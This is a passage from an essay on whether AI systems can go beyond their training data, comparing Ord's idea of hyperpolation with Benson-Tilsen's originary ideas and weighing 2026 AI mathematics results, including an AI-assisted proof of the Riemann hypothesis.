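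We can try his method by moving to a different kind of arithmetic. On a clock with six hours, numbered 0 to 5, multiplication always has exactly one answer. For instance, 4 × 2 = 8, which is 2 on this clock. But 4 × 5 = 20, which is also 2, so "2 divided by 4" could be either 2 or 5. Division therefore doesn't always have exactly one answer here, which gives some support to his feeling.

It isn't conclusive, though. Among positive fractions, we can take division as basic and define a × b as a/(1/b). Both operations always work there, and each can be defined from the other. The clock shows that multiplication is available more widely than division, but we need a further argument to conclude that 12/4 = 3 *because* 3 × 4 = 12.

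### How this compares with hyperpolation

A reader of the essay compared it to an argument by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, that thought experiments can separate variables that people have conflated. For example, children often judge the amount of water in a glass by the water's height, so they say there is more after an experimenter pours it into a taller, thinner glass. Benson-Tilsen liked the comparison, which also helps show how his idea relates to Ord's.

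Suppose a child has only ever seen glasses of one width, so the height and amount of water have always been perfectly correlated. Ord would ask how much water a wider glass holds when filled to the same height. Answering that is hyperpolation, because width never varied in the child's experience. A child who answers "the same amount" is using extrusion, but a glass twice as wide holds four times as much. Benson-Tilsen would ask whether height and amount were ever the same thing, and would pour water into glasses of different widths to find out. In the sidewalk example, nobody threw water on the sidewalk while the records were being made, so predicting what will happen when someone does is also hyperpolation, and throwing the water shows which theory was right.

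Ord uses the known cases to predict what happens in a wider domain, whereas Benson-Tilsen studies the wider domain to understand the cases we already have. Ord has to choose between many surfaces that fit the data equally well. Benson-Tilsen mostly avoids this problem, because we can work out what happens on a torus without guessing. His wider domains also needn't have extra dimensions. A cylinder has two, like the plane, and a collection of axiom systems has no coordinates, so Ord's definition doesn't apply to it. Ord goes on to discuss AI, but Benson-Tilsen draws no conclusion in this essay about what AI systems can do.

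Ord and Benson-Tilsen both think that two descriptions can agree on every known case and still differ in value. Benson-Tilsen imagines someone adjusting Aristotle's theory of motion until it makes the same predictions as Galileo's about ordinary objects. Galileo's theory would still be more useful, because it would be easier to adapt to understand electromagnetism. Ord's ripple has a similar advantage over the equation with the unexplained 400, because it extends beyond the slice.

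Benson-Tilsen still relies on guesswork to some extent, because he has to decide what his terms mean in the wider domain. The shortest path along the surface between two points is also the straight line through space in the plane, but usually not on a cylinder. If we measured distance straight through the inside, the waist would be equidistant after all, since every point on it is 1 unit from the middle of the cylinder. We can't tell from circles in the plane which kind of distance to use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen sensibly specifies distance along the surface, and admits more generally that dropping an assumption may be hard and ambiguous. He says that statements acquire their new meanings by a process that is "unexplained but hopefully not completely arbitrary".

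## Can AI systems find wider structures for themselves?

In the ripple example, the scientists know from the start that their curve may be a slice through a surface. Discoverers often have to notice for themselves that there is a wider structure to look for. In 2024 Ord thought AI systems were bad at this, and that this weakness was a big part of why they weren't more creative.

Ord accepted that the best systems could write stories and songs we would call creative if a friend had written them. But the systems had trained on far more than any friend could read or hear, and a song seems less original once we learn that its author knew hundreds like it. Even a good parody of Oscar Wilde exaggerates his existing style, which is only extrapolation in Ord's loose sense. Ord saw no clear case of an AI system breaking away from everything before it, as Allen Ginsberg did in *Howl*. He also found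 it suggestive that *foundation models*, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science.

To fit creative work into his definitions, Ord imagines that a model has an implicit function q that gives the quality q(x) of an image, song or text x. The works in the training data are much better than random arrangements of pixels or notes, so they serve as examples of high quality. The model's task is to find new points where q is also high. This is easiest close to the examples or between them. It is much harder to tell good work from bad away from the subspace or manifold that contains the examples.

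### Turning a photograph into a video

Ord knew of some AI systems that already hyperpolated well. Given a single photograph, they generate the next few seconds of video. All the pixels in a photograph show the same moment, so predicting a later moment is hyperpolation. In one of his examples, Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion correctly moves a train forward while its smoke stays where it is.

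These systems learned from videos. Each training example paired a first frame with the frames that followed, so the systems saw complete solutions to the kind of problem they would face. Similarly, a program could study moisture maps of ten thousand fields, along with the readings from one footpath in each. Given only the path readings from a new field, it could then make a decent guess about the ground on either side. The program would be hyperpolating from the path, but if the new field resembles the others, it could do this mostly by interpolating and extrapolating from its training data. Ord presumes the video systems work this way.

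The program also didn't have to discover that fields have two dimensions, because the people who drew the maps had already done so. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence about whether a system could leave the space of all its training data. Ord wasn't sure what lesson to draw, but he suggested that it might be better to train specialised systems on examples of particular kinds of hyperpolation than to hope that general models would go beyond their training data unaided.

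### How evolution gets somewhere new

Three billion years ago all life was single-celled, and evolution has since produced eyes, wings and brains. Ord asks how evolution could specify such things and how it could select the useful ones. Mutation makes new traits possible, because changing a few letters of DNA can give an organism a trait that none of its ancestors had. Organisms whose traits are useful in their environment then leave more descendants. Over many generations, these small changes can add up to very large ones.

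Artists sometimes use a similar trick. William Burroughs made poems from random words cut from a newspaper. Ord points out that one could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, although the theory goes well beyond the Bible's ideas.

This suggests that, for an AI system that writes text, testing new ideas is harder than specifying them, since it can in principle produce any sequence of words. In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, which provides some of the selection that the environment provides in evolution. But it can't check whether a new definition is worth making.

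### Ideas that a mind doesn't copy

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a written dialogue from mid-2025 between Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who also works on AI alignment. In it, Benson-Tilsen argues from how minds acquire concepts. He calls an idea *originary* if the mind that has it arrived at it without copying, even if someone else had it first. He thinks children mostly form the concept of a chair for themselves and then attach the word "chair" to it. In his view, large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast quantities of text, don't do this. He thinks that when we ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near, we are really asking about the ability to gain originary ideas.

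At the start of the dialogue, Demski gave about a 50% chance that AI would start to improve itself explosively before 2030. Benson-Tilsen suspected that people with such views see AI succeed at more and more tasks and tacitly conclude that it will soon succeed at truly new ones. He wanted to know what justifies this induction.

He imagines that the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight. From that trend we might predict that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper, but the more powerful vehicles that did arrive needed ideas that had nothing to do with horses. He describes each new idea as another dimension, much as Ord does, and says that we start at or near zero on most of them. We can't tell from a steady rise along the dimensions we already have when anyone will find the next one.

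Benson-Tilsen attributed the recent rise to LLMs absorbing human writing, a source he thought was already being used in full. The writing also leaves out most of how people think. Mathematicians publish the finished proof and rarely describe the false starts and half-formed ideas that came before it, so a system that learns from their papers gets little information about how they found it.

### What Demski replied

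Demski agreed that human writing sets a limit for a system that only imitates it, but said that AI companies had changed their methods twice. They first trained models on people's judgements of which answers were better, which raised the limit to roughly what people can recognise as good. They then trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so that a model tries many lines of reasoning and learns from those that work. This moves the limit closer to what we can test, and we can test performance far above the human level.

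He also described two higher limits. The *deductive closure* of human knowledge is everything that follows from combining what people already know. The *inductive closure* adds whatever one can infer from patterns in that knowledge, then everything that follows from those additions, and so on. Demski thought that even reaching the deductive closure would make AI much better than human experts at answering questions.

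The inductive closure is much less definite than the deductive closure, which is determined by the premises and the rules of logic. What we can infer by induction depends on which structures we find plausible to begin with, as in the choice between the ripple and extrusion. If a system's assumptions give almost no weight to a certain kind of structure, more inferences of the same sort may never lead to it.

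Demski's evidence for the inductive closure was "Connecting the Dots", an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. As Demski describes it, they trained LLMs on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function without showing them its code, but the models could sometimes write the code. For instance, if the function added five, a model trained on examples such as 2 giving 7 and 10 giving 15 might then write a program that adds five.

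Benson-Tilsen replied that this only shows a model attaching a new label to a concept it already has. That seems right for a function like "add five", which appears in countless programs. The task is also more like finding the equation of Ord's curve than finding the ripple behind it. But the model did infer something nobody had told it, so the experiment still counts against the idea that LLMs can only repeat what they have read.

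Demski worried that Benson-Tilsen could always redefine creativity as whatever AI hadn't done yet. Demski preferred to treat creativity as several abilities that come in degrees, such as combining concepts in useful new ways and forming new concepts while working on an unfamiliar problem. He expected that LLMs trained to prove harder and harder theorems would eventually have to invent new abstractions.

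Demski had another argument that didn't depend on creativity. Researchers have published many ideas about AI that nobody has combined in one system. An AI that could search them all and write the code might speed up research enormously, even if people supplied all the originality. Benson-Tilsen doubted that it would more than double the speed of the research that matters, because he thought the missing ideas were of a kind that most people never have. He put the chance that work like OpenAI's would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%. By the end of the dialogue, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%.

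### Cantor's theorem from scratch

It would help to have a task that both sides accept as a test. In *Is AGI Really Decades Away?*, an episode of the podcast *Doom Debates*, host Liron Shapira (2025) and Benson-Tilsen discussed the least impressive task that AI would be unable to do within two years. The proposed task was to prove Cantor's theorem from scratch.

Cantor's theorem says that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. A set of three things, for example, has eight subsets, including the empty set and the whole set. If we pair each member of a set with one of its subsets, we can collect every member that doesn't belong to the subset it is paired with. This collection can't be any of the paired subsets, because for each of them, the member paired with it is in either that subset or the collection, but not both. So every pairing leaves out at least one subset.

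The proof is short, but an LLM's ordinary training text already includes it, so reproducing it shows very little. "From scratch" presumably means without having learned the theorem or the set theory that grew out of it, so this tests for originary ideas rather than new ones. A system that had learned modern mathematics from people wouldn't pass, even if it proved a very hard new theorem. The two years end in November 2027.

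### The mathematics of 2026

AI systems have since produced new results, which removed one of Ord's reasons for thinking they couldn't go beyond their training data. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ord was impressed because the disproof connected two areas of mathematics that people hadn't known were related.

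Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divided the AI results up to that summer into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Noam Brown of OpenAI made a similar point when he said that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics", as quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a known estimate by not much more than √x. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

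Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of where the ideas came from. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers. One proof of that version, by Stepanov, depends on counting the solutions of an equation. He constructs a polynomial that has a repeated root at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root ten times over, there can be at most ten solutions.

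Alpöge calls the new proof a descendant of Stepanov's. The obstacle was that we normally detect repeated roots by differentiating, and it isn't clear what it would mean to differentiate a whole number. New ideas from a simpler problem led him and Claude to try imitating repeated roots with *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts to deal with primes up to X, and Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". For primes up to a million, the chain would have a thousand lifts.

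The proof therefore seems to be more than a recombination of known methods, but it doesn't build a new framework from nothing. Stepanov's method, theta lifts and the analogy between polynomials and whole numbers are all much older than the proof. People had already found the wider structure that contains both polynomials and whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude found a way to make a method from one part of that structure work in another part, where an essential ingredient was missing. This looks like the sort of abstraction that Demski expected theorem-proving to require.

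It is harder to say how much of this Claude did on its own. Alpöge says he had Claude combine two quite different ideas from the simpler problem and guided it to the right setting in which to apply them. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline begins with OpenAI's announcement on 6 October about a "Stepanov determinant", so they also had earlier work to start from.

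An earlier Riemann result from Anthropic involved less mathematical guidance. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes a report that a staff member who wasn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR warns that simple prompts like this can hide the expertise people contribute by training the model, checking the solution and choosing the problem, as a person did here.

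### Proofs, questions and concepts

Ord thinks choosing the problem is a large part of the work. He said in July 2026 that inventing a new branch of mathematics impresses him more than proving a difficult theorem. One of his examples comes from the nineteenth century, when mathematicians began to ask questions such as how many corners a four-dimensional cube has. A square has four and an ordinary cube has eight, so the answer, 16, is easy to guess. But it took imagination to treat the number of dimensions as something that could vary, much as Ord's scientists turn the constant 400 into a variable. He said that AI systems hadn't shown they could do this at all, though he didn't claim they never would.

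By that standard, the Riemann proof isn't enough, because Riemann posed the question in 1859. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) reports that less than a week after the news of the proof, a fellow researcher told him that AI can't be truly creative because no AI has come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. The colleague's standard is severe, since hardly any human mathematician would meet it.

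The charge is less fair to Ord. His 2024 paper already gave non-Euclidean geometry and quantum mechanics as examples of ideas that open new directions, and he repeated the point about new branches four months before the proof. But he had also treated the absence of new results as a sign that AI couldn't hyperpolate. Now that there are many such results, he needs better evidence that posing questions is a separate ability and not just the next one AI will gain. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to a move the program AlphaGo played in 2016 that professional Go players first took for a mistake and later admired.

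De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs fail on both counts. Ord also values understanding for its own sake, so he would probably count this as a loss. But an AI system could have found an idea even if people don't understand it. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, and if they do, they may find insight that was already in it.

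Demski's standard is the easiest of the three to meet, because it requires only that AI systems show some creativity and gain more as they improve. Claude's part in the proof fits that standard well. It also fits Demski's view that the limit lies at whatever we can test. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything "you can definitely test".

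Benson-Tilsen asks for something hard to test in this way. In the dialogue with Demski, he predicted that in the next few years LLMs probably wouldn't come up, on their own, with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as the ones humans come up with. He has said elsewhere that this is a narrower target than proving something new and non-trivial. New definitions alone wouldn't count for much, because a short script could print thousands by combining known properties of topological spaces, and a few might even be useful. He would be surprised if mathematicians took lots of concepts directly from LLMs' reasoning and built further theory on them.

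The chain of theta lifts could become one such concept if number theorists start using it on other problems. But it would be only one example, and Alpöge had guided Claude to the place where the chain was needed.
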